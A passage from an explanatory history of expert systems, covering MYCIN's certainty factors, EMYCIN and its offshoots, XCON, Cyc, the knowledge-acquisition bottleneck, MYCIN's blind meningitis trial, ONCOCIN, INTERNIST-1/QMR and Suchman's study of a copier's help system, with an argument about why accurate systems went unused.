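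The sum assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but a serious burn is one of the things that weaken a patient's defences, so the second rule partly repeats the first and 0.8 is too high. The builders knew this. They had put overlapping rules into MYCIN on purpose, so that it could still reach a conclusion when a test result was missing, and they relied on the doctors who wrote the rules to group related evidence together or lower the numbers. If many rules bear on one conclusion, the method stops separating strong evidence from weak, since ten rules at 0.4 each combine to give 0.99.

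MYCIN also ignored any condition whose factor did not exceed 0.2, mainly to spare doctors pointless questions. If two rules each supported *Streptococcus* at 0.1, they would combine to 0.19, and MYCIN would still ignore it. The builders admitted that the threshold was arbitrary and that they had tried and failed to derive the scheme from probability theory. The experts' numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The scheme worked anyway because doctors treat a serious infection by covering several likely causes at once, so MYCIN only had to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and four or five grades of strength would have been enough for that. Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model* describes how the method became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, including many in fields where nobody had checked whether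 such rough grading was adequate.

### The same engine with other rules

MYCIN's inference engine handled symbols without regard to their meaning, so the Stanford group could remove the medical knowledge and keep the rest. They called the result EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes two systems that engineers built by adding new rules to it.

SACON advised engineers on how to set up MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings behave under load. MARC offered so many options that learning to use them all took about a year. From answers about a wing's material, size, supports and loads, SACON estimated the worst stresses and recommended one of 36 kinds of analysis. It needed 170 rules. The expert spent about two months explaining the work and formulating the knowledge, and writing and testing the rules took about two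 more. Together, that was around four hours a rule. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, had 63 rules and took three days, or about an hour a rule. But its knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had yet corrected it.

Two such different subjects show that the engine was independent of medicine. The engineers who built SACON found only a few traces of the engine's medical origin, mostly in the wording of questions and advice. Newell (1984), in his *Foreword* to the MYCIN book, regarded EMYCIN as a way to pass on what its builders had learned about a whole class of problems. Other groups did the same with their own programs, and companies soon sold *shells*, which were engines without rules, to which customers could add their own. According to Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, a successful British system typically found faults in one piece of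 equipment, had fewer than 100 rules and ran on a personal computer.

SACON and CLOT each started with an empty knowledge base, so SACON gained nothing from MYCIN's knowledge of infections, and CLOT gained nothing from SACON's knowledge. What carried over was the engine, the editing tools, which had improved between the two projects, and the engineers' experience. The engineers did get faster. Bennett and Engelmore estimated that once SACON's first 170 rules were in place, adding another would take two hours instead of four. If generality is measured by how fast a system acquires new skills, the team made some progress but the program made none.

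### Problems chosen to fit

MYCIN's builders attributed part of its success to a careful choice of task. In *Major Lessons from This Work* they listed the conditions that made a problem suitable for their method. The possible answers had to be listed in advance. The data had to be a single snapshot, with no new results arriving while the program worked. The subject had to be narrow enough for people to write down in a reasonable time, and a limited set of terms had to be enough to describe every case. They also wanted problems hard enough that practitioners consulted books or colleagues, but not so hard that an expert needed dozens of hours to solve them.

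Each of these conditions removes some work that an open situation would require. MYCIN judged each of the 120 organisms on its list separately on its evidence, so it never had to search more than three billion possible combinations to find the six most likely. It could not propose an organism missing from the list. The snapshot meant that the problem did not change while the program ran or in response to its advice. The closed vocabulary meant that somebody else had already translated the patient's illness into terms such as "rod" and "Gram-negative".

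EMYCIN suited diagnosis and classification but handled planning and construction poorly. Even in MYCIN, the part that put together a drug treatment had to balance several constraints, and the builders wrote special procedures for it because ordinary rules could not easily express the comparisons. They gave up the EMYCIN framework when they built VM, which monitored patients continuously, and ONCOCIN, which helped manage cancer treatment. They described EMYCIN's generality as strongly bounded and saw a parallel with earlier attempts at a general problem solver.

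MYCIN also could not detect when a case lay outside its limits. The AI pioneer John McCarthy once tested it by entering that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted the information. It had a rule that men are not pregnant, but none linking pregnancy to the places a sample can come from. An expert system is called *brittle* when it fails abruptly and without warning just outside the cases its makers foresaw. The gap did little harm in ordinary use because a doctor would never deliberately enter such a thing, but it shows that MYCIN depended on its users for common sense. People who knew no medicine, including one of the book's authors, ran into similar errors by accident.

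MYCIN's recommendations matched those of Stanford's specialists in a blind comparison, but people had already described the cases in the program's terms. This dependence on people makes the results hard to extend to cases that haven't been prepared this way.

### XCON's thousands of rules

XCON is the best example of growth on an industrial scale. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started it in 1978, under the name R1, for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker. A customer's order for one of DEC's VAX machines listed processors, memory boards, disk drives, cabinets and cables, but often left out parts or included ones that didn't fit together. XCON corrected the order and laid out the components. It worked forward from the order instead of backward from a goal, applying one constraint after another until it had a complete machine.

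Bachant and McDermott reported in 1984 that XCON had grown from 777 rules in 1980 to 3,303 in late 1983. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that by 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. This was because DEC kept bringing out new products, and a rule about last year's cabinet was wrong for the new one. In 1989, Barker and O'Connor put the net benefit to DEC at more than $40 million a year.

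The upkeep was expensive but small compared with that benefit. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher who helped found two expert-system companies, said at a 2018 reunion of the field's pioneers that maintaining XCON cost DEC $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars (Computer History Museum transcript, *AI*, 2018). If half of 6,200 rules changed each year, that is roughly $870 per changed rule, though the budget presumably paid for other work too. The $40 million is an estimate by people with an interest in the project, but XCON would have been worth keeping even if they had overstated the benefit tenfold.

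XCON was a commercial success, but it only ever configured DEC computers. The way engineers add rules explains why. Bennett and Engelmore describe three phases. The team first decides what the system is for and how it will reason, then writes the main sets of rules, which soon cover the common cases, and finally adds individual rules for obscure cases. By the last phase, each new rule helps with fewer orders or patients than the one before.

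Rules also have to be consistent with one another, which gets harder to ensure as they accumulate. A set of 777 rules has about 300,000 pairs that might conflict, while a set of 6,200 has about 19 million, so eight times as many rules produce 64 times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact in practice, and EMYCIN had a checker that caught rules whose conditions duplicated each other. But such a checker compares the form of rules, and MYCIN's builders found that they still had to run the program on actual cases to learn whether its rules were good.

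A rule that a certain board needs a certain cabinet is useful only to a program that deals with that board. The rule doesn't include the reason boards need cabinets, so it doesn't help configure a rival's computer, let alone diagnose an infection. DEC reused XCON's descriptions of its parts in XSEL, a companion program that helped sales staff put orders together, but XSEL dealt with the same products. The record of hand-written rules therefore supports the claim that adding expertise to a narrow system does not make it general.

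### Cyc and common sense by hand

Perhaps the rules were about the wrong things. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked knowledge that everybody has, such as that people can't be in two places at once, that a glass held upside down will spill, and that only women have amniotic fluid. He began the Cyc project in 1984 to write such knowledge down. The next year, he and two colleagues published an article whose title named the two problems they hoped to overcome, brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

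Lenat's theory was that a program in an unfamiliar situation needs more general knowledge to fall back on, and distant examples from which to draw analogies. MYCIN had no general knowledge to supplement its rules about infection. Cyc would have layers of knowledge about bodies, objects, time and intentions that any expert program could use. People would enter the first part by hand. After about ten years, Cyc would have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and add most of the rest itself, asking a person for help when needed. On this theory, adding knowledge produces generality only once a system has passed a threshold that no narrow program comes near.

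Lenat reported in 1995 that Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years and that his staff had entered about a million statements by hand. At that rate, the expected hundred million would have taken ten thousand person-years, so the plan depended on Cyc learning to read. In one of Lenat's demonstrations, a user searched for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc found a photograph with a caption about a man helping his daughter take her first steps. No word in the caption matched the search, but Cyc had inferred that parents are happy when their children learn to walk and that happy people smile.

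Outsiders were less impressed. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions, found that Cyc could handle prepared examples like the picture search but lacked much of the knowledge he had hoped to ask about. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour explicit knowledge in AI, complained in 2015 that the project had published too little for anyone to judge how well it worked. In a 2025 obituary for Cyc, Yuxi Liu estimated that the project had collected some 30 million statements, using 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and found no sign that it had ever started to learn mainly by itself. Lenat spent his last years arguing, with Marcus, that LLMs should borrow from Cyc because it can show every step of its reasoning.

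Cyc is the most direct test anyone has made of the idea that enough hand-written knowledge adds up to generality, and the test went badly. The result doesn't show why. Generality may have required more knowledge than any affordable staff could write, or logical sentences may be a poor form for common sense however many there are. LLMs later learned a good deal of common sense from text, but they don't show which explanation is right, because they differ from Cyc both in where their knowledge comes from and in how they store it, as adjustable numbers rather than logical sentences.

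### What the builders blamed

By the early 1980s, people in the field called their main difficulty the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*, which Bennett and Engelmore describe as well known. Before a system could do anything, somebody had to get the expertise out of an expert and into a form the program could use. MYCIN's builders tried several ways around this. Tools that let experts correct the rules directly were of some use in simple fields, but experts in more complex fields seemed to have less time to spare. No tool could reconcile experts who used different concepts, so the team gave one person authority over the whole knowledge base. They also considered having a program read journal articles, but decided that preparing simplified versions for it would take as much thought as writing the rules.

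Another problem was what the rules left out. MYCIN's builders had expected that a knowledge base good enough to treat patients would also be good enough to teach students, and found that it wasn't. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey, who had built the teaching program, argued that the rules were shortcuts through a deeper model of disease that the experts hadn't included. For instance, one rule advised against the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to risk stained teeth to save a child's life, but a program with only the rule can't recognise the exception. Shadbolt reports a similar criticism by the AI researcher Luc Steels, who called for a second generation of expert systems that would keep a model of causes beneath their rules.

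This diagnosis and the one about brittleness describe the same defect, since a rule without its reasons is the kind that fails without warning in an unusual case. But deeper knowledge would have made the bottleneck worse. Someone would have had to get the causal model, as well as the rules, from the experts, and the builders noted that a larger, more detailed rule set was harder to build and maintain.

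Few of these programs learned from the cases they handled. A relative of DENDRAL did learn rules about chemical measurements, as Newell mentions, and it had a clear theory of molecules to guide it. MYCIN's builders lacked the resources to try, and they saw that if a chain of six rules ends in bad advice, it is hard to tell which rule is at fault. They left the expert to find the faulty rule, so improving the program still required the human work that learning was supposed to reduce.

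The pioneers who met in 2018 gave a more mixed account, according to the Computer History Museum's transcript. Feigenbaum remembered asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America, and he answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Lenat blamed tools so complicated that customers switched off their best features. Others blamed managers; Feigenbaum's company, IntelliCorp, had gone through five chief executives. Brad Allen of the firm Inference thought that early government money had given everyone a false idea of demand. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, said that the demand had never existed, but Lenat and Peter Friedland flatly disagreed.

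The founders were explaining thirty years later why their companies shrank, and a company can fail for reasons unrelated to what its software can learn. Several of them described programs that earned back their cost many times over for a single client. Their disagreement about markets is therefore weak evidence about whether the software could become general. But the people who sold the systems kept returning to the bottleneck even while they disagreed about much else, which suggests that it was more than an excuse made by programmers.

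Harmon also described how several of the old expert-system vendors moved into *business rules* during the 1990s and 2000s. This software applies a bank's or government agency's regulations automatically. It used much the same engines as expert systems, and it found steady customers. Harmon said the difference was that the knowledge was already written in rulebooks, so nobody had to interview experts about judgments they had never put into words. This success is what one would expect if getting the knowledge had been the main obstacle to expert systems, although banks also had legal reasons to buy the software.

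### What learning from text changed

MYCIN's builders considered having their program learn directly from the text of journal articles and textbooks, but dropped the idea. LLMs now do this on a vast scale. People still write examples and grade answers, but within a few years LLMs gained the breadth of knowledge that Cyc's staff could not achieve by typing it in.

Expert systems seem to have stayed narrow because knowledge was hard to acquire, and their conversations with users seem to have had little to do with it. If difficult users had been the obstacle, an easier source of knowledge should have made little difference to the systems' breadth. Yet programs became broader when the supply of knowledge changed, even though users were as forgetful and impatient in 2023 as they had been in 1983.

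Several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell which of them made the new systems more general. Learning from text made them both broader and easier to talk to, because it also taught them ordinary language. Over the same period, computing power grew enormously and neural networks replaced explicit rules. Nobody has run an experiment that would separate these causes, such as giving an engine like MYCIN's millions of good rules that another program had extracted from books.

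Those who think interaction was the problem all along can reply that getting knowledge out of an expert is itself an interaction. Bennett and Engelmore describe it that way. In the first weeks, the expert doesn't understand the program and has never had to explain exactly what he does, while the engineers know so little of his field that they search for comparisons with earlier projects. What helped most with SACON was role play. An engineer pretended to be EMYCIN and asked for one fact or rule after another, so that the expert could see what the program would need from him. Building this common ground took months. On this view, business rules and LLMs owe their success to an earlier exchange, in which the writers of rulebooks and textbooks had already done the explaining.

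The reply is right about a large part of the work, and it supports the claim that communication limits the making of software. It doesn't support the separate claim that communication with users limits the value of software once it exists. It also rests on the assumption that expertise is already complete and only needs to be passed on. MYCIN's builders found that medical experts disagreed about what was known, and that setting up a knowledge base meant inventing new concepts. An expert who could program would not have needed to explain her knowledge to anyone, but she would still have had to do this work.

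Text has not removed the need to ask experts, either, because much of what they know has never been written down. Friedland told the 2018 meeting about a master sergeant at Travis Air Force Base who retired after forty years. The Air Force immediately hired him back as a consultant, at far more than his old pay, because it expected its scheduling of cargo planes to get 50% worse without him.

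## Why accurate expert systems went unused

MYCIN's builders put the knowledge for one narrow field into rules, and outside specialists rated its advice about as highly as that of Stanford's own experts. Yet doctors never used it routinely on a ward. A lack of knowledge explains at most a small part of this, so MYCIN is a better test than most expert systems of the claim that the value of capable software depends on how well people can use it.

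### A blind trial with ten patients

Two early trials left the builders unsure how good MYCIN was. In each, specialists read its advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved of about 75% of it. The builders had hoped for 90%. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it had no "adequate sense of how sick this patient is". *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the builders' book, explains that they also did not know what score a human expert would have received.

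The third trial, reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It tested MYCIN on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, and the team wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN received only the information in these summaries. Five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student received the same information, and they could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Together with the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

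| Prescriber | Favourable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

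MYCIN came first, but its lead of two ratings over the best specialist was too small to show that it was better. It also recommended drugs sparingly. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable microbe, but in six of the ten cases the doctors gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

The judges often disagreed. A later analysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, found that two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time. They approved about 54% of prescriptions, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Disagreement on this scale pushes everyone's score towards the middle. The trial could still separate a specialist from a student, but it might have missed a moderate difference between MYCIN and the faculty. Letsinger also scored the judges' own prescriptions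 as entries, and half of the judges beat MYCIN. The judges may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

The trial could not show whether MYCIN would help on a ward, because it used only prepared summaries and no doctor had to consult the program with a patient waiting. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of the article, Yu and colleagues listed as open questions whether doctors would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

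### Half an hour at the terminal

MYCIN's builders describe what a consultation would have involved in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, which she would have had to retype. MYCIN ran on SUMEX, a research computer shared with other projects. When SUMEX was busy, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

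The builders considered connecting SUMEX to the laboratory's computers, but they lacked the resources and knew that a research machine would still have been too unreliable for a hospital. They also doubted that doctors would want the advice. Their data showed that doctors needed help choosing antibiotics, but most doctors seemed quite satisfied with their own choices.

MYCIN's builders never put it on a ward because they were sure that doctors would reject it. They wrote that the program was fully operational and that a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra work. Doctors therefore never had the chance to refuse MYCIN, although people often cite it as an accurate system that doctors wouldn't use. The builders had worked closely with doctors for years and were probably right, but their prediction was never tested.

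The obstacles they listed also differ in kind. A faster computer would have removed the pauses, and a cable and some programming would have removed most of the retyping. These obstacles support the claim that poor conditions of use can make a good program worthless, but they are weak evidence that interactive competence is hard to build, because neither remedy requires a machine that understands people.

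### Why MYCIN asked all the questions

One obstacle did concern the conversation itself. A doctor who knew from the start that her patient had just had brain surgery could not tell MYCIN until it reached that question.

This was a consequence of how MYCIN reasoned. If doctors had been free to begin by describing the patient, the program would have had to understand unrestricted English. The builders thought this was extremely difficult for a computer and worried that working on it would slow down everything else. Backward chaining from a goal let MYCIN control the exchange and ask narrow questions that doctors could answer in a word or two. The builders wrote that their wish to avoid processing language explained "in large part" why they chose this method. They noted the irony that, in trying to spare doctors a program that misunderstood them, they had produced one that doctors couldn't interrupt.

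Alain Bonnet, a French researcher who visited the group in the mid-1970s, tried to remedy this with BAOBAB, a program that would read a doctor's opening description of a patient. It never worked well enough to become part of MYCIN. The group had more success with a module that answered doctors' questions at the end of a consultation, though new users needed time to learn which phrasings it could interpret.

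BAOBAB is the best evidence in MYCIN's history that dealing with people was harder than expert work. In the same decade that the group matched specialists at prescribing, it failed to make BAOBAB reliably read a paragraph about a patient. But the group put far more effort into prescribing, which was the purpose of the whole project. BAOBAB was one visitor's research, and MYCIN's builders had deliberately avoided working on language. LLMs now read such paragraphs easily, so this obstacle, at least, was not permanent.

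### ONCOCIN and the paper form

The group began designing its next program, ONCOCIN, in 1979 and chose its subject with these problems in mind. ONCOCIN helped doctors follow *protocols*, detailed plans for experimental cancer treatment that specify which drugs to give and when. Doctors in Stanford's cancer clinic already filled in a paper sheet for each patient at every visit. ONCOCIN put that sheet on a screen, so the program replaced an existing task instead of adding one. Using it took 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal, and doctors could use it unaided after 30 minutes of training.

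The form also meant that the program didn't have to understand language. A number typed into the box for white blood cells was already labelled, so the program could accept facts in any order and reason forward from them. Doctors could skip most boxes and go back to change their answers. ONCOCIN required only the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation treatment. Two programs ran side by side. The *Interviewer* collected the data and passed each relevant answer to the *Reasoner*, which had usually worked out a treatment by the time the doctor finished typing. The doctor could then accept the recommendation or change it.

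The designers took similar care over small things. They studied how information moved through the clinic, showed doctors mock-ups and revised them until everyone was satisfied. A consultant advised them to arrange the number keys like those on a push-button telephone, because more doctors had used push-button telephones than calculators. The designers labelled the keys "Next Blank" rather than "Next Field", a term only programmers would have found natural.

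The designers still misjudged what doctors would tolerate. When the Reasoner needed a fact that wasn't on the sheet, the first version annoyed doctors by interrupting them to ask for it, so the designers moved such questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. The program also required a reason for every change of dose, even when a doctor had only rounded it to suit the size of the pills, so the oncologists on the team supplied a range for each drug within which no reason was needed. The most popular addition, which was unrelated to medical reasoning, printed the note that doctors normally had to dictate after each visit. Doctors were much keener to use ONCOCIN once it could do this.

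By 1984 doctors had been using ONCOCIN in the clinic for three years, though only for some patients and protocols. This was more clinical use than MYCIN had achieved, but the interface may not explain the difference, because the projects differed in other ways. ONCOCIN's protocols were written down before the project began, whereas MYCIN's experts had to put their judgment into words. ONCOCIN also had a team of 29 people and a data manager in the clinic whenever the program was running. The chapter by ONCOCIN's builders gives no figures for how often doctors chose to use the program or followed its advice.

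### What doctors said they wanted

While they were designing ONCOCIN, the group also surveyed doctors. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report the answers of 146 physicians, who rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to +2. These are some of the averages:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions | 1.42 |
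| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to speech and not require typing | 0.26 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |

The doctors ranked explanation first among 15 capabilities a program might have. They didn't expect a program to be infallible, perhaps because they didn't expect that of their colleagues either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice without explaining it, however accurate it was.

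These priorities fit badly with the builders' reasons for giving up on MYCIN. MYCIN could already explain its reasoning, which was the doctors' first demand. The builders expected it to fail because it took too much time and typing, but the doctors ranked effort and typing far down their list, probably partly because 46% of them had no experience with computers. Of 17 possible effects of consultation programs, they considered less efficient use of their time the least likely, though they might have changed their minds after using MYCIN for half an hour. The 29 other people who answered, mostly medical researchers and people working in medical computing, rated low effort at 1.19. The survey is therefore good evidence of what doctors valued in a consultant, but not of what would have stopped them from using one.

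The sample was also local and partly self-selected. Eighty-five of the doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliates, and 88 more who received the questionnaire did not return it.

In another part of the survey, doctors were more willing to accept programs that assisted them than ones that took over some of their work. Teach and Shortliffe suspected that this was why CT scanners had spread quickly while programs that took patients' histories had not, even though these programs were accurate and reliable. A scanner gives doctors more information and leaves the patient's care to them.

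### The end of the Greek Oracle

A group in Pittsburgh came to a similar view through its work on INTERNIST-1, which diagnosed illnesses across all of general internal medicine, a far wider field than MYCIN's. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs partly because early developers had worked from an over-ambitious model. In this "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor brings the whole case to the machine and waits for its verdict.

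*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how the doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, enter them and wait as it slowly worked towards a diagnosis. One case took 60 to 90 minutes. The program was designed to take over the whole diagnosis, but Miller and his colleagues came to see that doctors rarely need this, because few of them lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult.

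In the 1980s the group therefore rebuilt INTERNIST-1 as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of desktop computer tools that used the same medical knowledge. A doctor could enter a few findings and get an answer within seconds or minutes. In one of Miller's examples, a doctor enters a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR lists 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Doctors could also propose a diagnosis and see which findings supported it, which expected ones were missing and what to check next. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the change as a move to a more interactive approach under the user's control.

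Removing the obstacles MYCIN's builders had feared was not enough to keep QMR on the market. It was fast, ran on an ordinary office computer and left the doctor in charge. Masarie set up a company to sell it in 1990, and First Databank, part of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. But sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 nobody was selling QMR.

Miller suggests that buyers had too little training. When the group demonstrated QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians, doctors expected it to do things it couldn't and didn't know about some things it could do. An hour's lecture didn't correct this, even for very able doctors. They had to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. If Miller is right, QMR's remaining difficulty was a lack of common ground, since users didn't know what it could do. But he offers this only as a hypothesis,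 and he is writing about his own program. Upkeep may have mattered too. The group had put about 50 person-years into QMR's medical knowledge, and volunteers had done much of the compiling, which a company would normally have to pay for.

### Systems outside medicine

These medical programs all came from university research groups. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to find out what had become of an important group of commercial systems catalogued in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them.

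Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why these systems were short-lived. The most significant causes seemed to be managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from building it to maintaining it, or the company's priorities shifted. Only user acceptance directly concerns the people who used the software. Losing developers and neglecting maintenance have more to do with the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, since rules go out of date when nobody is left who understands them.

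Gill's figure of a third is hard to interpret without a comparison. Companies replace ordinary software too, and his result would mean much less if half the payroll programs in use in 1987 had also disappeared by 1992. The catalogue probably favoured systems that someone thought worth publicising, so the survival rate for all expert systems may have been lower. People asked years later why a project ended may also find it easier to blame a reorganisation than a program they had recommended.

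Surveys of published reports give conflicting impressions. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for expert systems in actual use and found few. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, nearly all in papers published since 1986, and some of these systems had cut tasks from days to minutes. The surveys may both be accurate, because many reports appeared after Mingers and Adlam had finished. But a published report shows only that a system was in use when the report was written, and according to Gill, many systems didn't last long after that.

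### Rival causes

Expert systems also had trouble getting funding, for reasons that had little to do with users. MYCIN's builders struggled to get grants for adding more knowledge once the program had become large and competent. Miller describes the same pattern in Pittsburgh. Agencies paid for research, and a program could lose its funding once it worked well enough to need only steady development, because they no longer regarded it as research.

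MYCIN still needed more knowledge about other infections, but Axline and Yu, two of the project's doctors, were leaving Stanford. The computer scientists had found flaws in the program's design and preferred to work on them in a new system.

Ageing knowledge is a less convincing explanation. At the time of the trial, MYCIN's advice on drugs was more recent than any textbook's. Its knowledge became obsolete after the builders had stopped work on it, so obsolescence can't be why they stopped. Active work ended in 1978, and within five years a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. Miller estimates that knowledge about treatment has a half-life of a few years, whereas only 1% to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease change in a year.

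There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits kept these programs out of hospitals. The doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey thought the programs were slightly unlikely to cause serious legal and ethical problems, though they expected patients to blame the computer for mistakes. But the question was general, most of the doctors had never used such a program, and an actual lawsuit might have changed their view.

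The builders' judgment is the best evidence that getting doctors to use the program was the decisive problem. They knew about the departures, the grants and their own boredom, and wrote that they might have ignored these if they had thought doctors would accept the program. However, they wrote this after starting ONCOCIN, a project based on that diagnosis. In *The Problem of Evaluation* they also argued that when users reject a program that performs like an expert, one can assume the fault lies in how it converses or in its equipment. This overlooks users who don't think they need advice, a problem the builders had expected with MYCIN.

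There may be no single reason accurate expert systems went unused. Teach and Shortliffe remark that one shortcoming is enough to make an otherwise good system unacceptable. Suppose a system survives only if users accept it, its developers stay, somebody maintains it, managers still want it and its funding continues. If each of these has an independent 80% chance, the system's chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Guaranteeing user acceptance raises this only to 41%, and so does removing any one of the other risks. The numbers are invented, and the risks are surely connected, since managers are more likely to keep paying for a program that people like. But the example shows how user acceptance can be an obstacle in many failures without being the bottleneck for expert systems in general.

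Case histories can show that an obstacle, such as having to retype laboratory results, existed and how it worked, but not what would have happened without it. Researchers later ran controlled trials of diagnostic programs, but the Stanford group could have run a simpler test in 1978 by putting MYCIN on two wards, paying a clerk on one of them to type in the laboratory results, and counting how many doctors on each ward used it again.

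## Studies of people using everyday software

MYCIN's builders predicted how doctors would behave at a terminal but never watched them use the program on a ward. In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, filmed people using a photocopier that contained a simple expert system.

### The copier and its help system

Customers had complained that one of Xerox's large copiers was too complicated. This puzzled the designers, since even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) describes spending about 20 hours in offices watching new users. They were visibly confused, and she was too, so she decided she needed films she could replay to find out why.

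The copier in her films had an "expert help system", a set of rules about copying jobs that controlled the instructions on a screen. Users first selected options to describe their originals and the copies they wanted. The system then chose a plan for the job and displayed the first step. When its sensors registered that the user had carried out a step, it displayed the next one. The designers assumed that anyone who followed the instructions was also following the plan.

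Suchman picked tasks that had given people trouble in offices and had people who had never used the system try them without her help. She encouraged them to work in pairs, and some did. Two people at a copier have to tell each other what they think is happening, so the film recorded their reasoning without a researcher having to ask for it. She transcribed the sessions in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, the few actions it could detect, what it did in response, and the designers' reason for that response.

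The sensors could register an open cover, a sheet in the feeder or a selection on the screen, but not speech, the contents of a page or what the users had been trying to do a minute earlier.

### Looking for the document cover

In one session, two users wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so they first had to copy each page on the glass, using a part called the Bound Document Aid. Their first page went like this:

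| What the users did | What the sensors registered | What the screen showed next |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled a latch and opened the aid | Aid open | Put the page on the glass and slide the document cover over it |
| Took the whole aid for the "document cover" and closed it | Aid closed | Open the aid |
| Discussed whether they had done the step correctly | Nothing | No change |
| Opened the aid again | Aid open | Put the page on the glass and slide the document cover over it |
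| Found the real cover inside the aid and closed it | Cover closed | Press Start |

To choose an instruction, the system worked backward from the last step of the plan and checked what each step required, much as MYCIN worked backward from a conclusion. Copying required the aid to be open, and the users had just closed it, so the screen showed the instruction to open it again. The same method worked well a little later, when they decided to recopy a page at a smaller size. The page was already on the glass and the cover was closed, so the system skipped those steps and went straight to Start.

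In the loop, however, nothing on the screen indicated a mistake. The users assumed, as people do in conversation, that a new instruction meant the last step was right. One concluded that they must have done it correctly, although the other laughed that she had "just banged it down" without sliding anything to the left. A person teaching them would have pointed to the right part. Suchman notes that people rarely repeat an instruction word for word unless the listener failed to hear it.

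Other users reached different conclusions in the same loop. One decided the machine was supposed to copy the page by itself, and waited. Another pair went back to the job description screen, found they had already filled it in, and wondered whether they had to do it again for every page.

Some misunderstandings gave even less warning. Two users wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages, and put only the first page in the feeder. The sensors registered a document, so the copier made four copies of that page. One user asked aloud whether it had made four of the first, and anyone listening would have understood what was wrong. She then replaced the first page with the second. The system still needed an empty feeder to finish the job, so the screen showed an instruction to remove the original, which she thought she had just done. She was waiting for the machine to copy page two,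 but it could not continue until she took that page out.

### Plans as resources

Suchman concluded that the designers had confused plans with what people actually do. People make plans, but a plan is necessarily vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will carry it out. She called what people do in response to those circumstances *situated action*. In her 1987 book, a revised version of the study, she compares a plan to a map and says it would be absurd to claim that a map controls a traveller's movements. Svein (2023) begins his course notes, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, with this passage.

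Suchman similarly argues that people understand each other in conversation mainly by noticing and repairing trouble as it arises, not by predicting what the other person will say. In a recorded consultation she cites, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no and adds that his feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. A form would have recorded only the "no". The doctor realises that the patient has misunderstood the word, explains that it means a very fast heartbeat, and gets an answer to the question he meant to ask.

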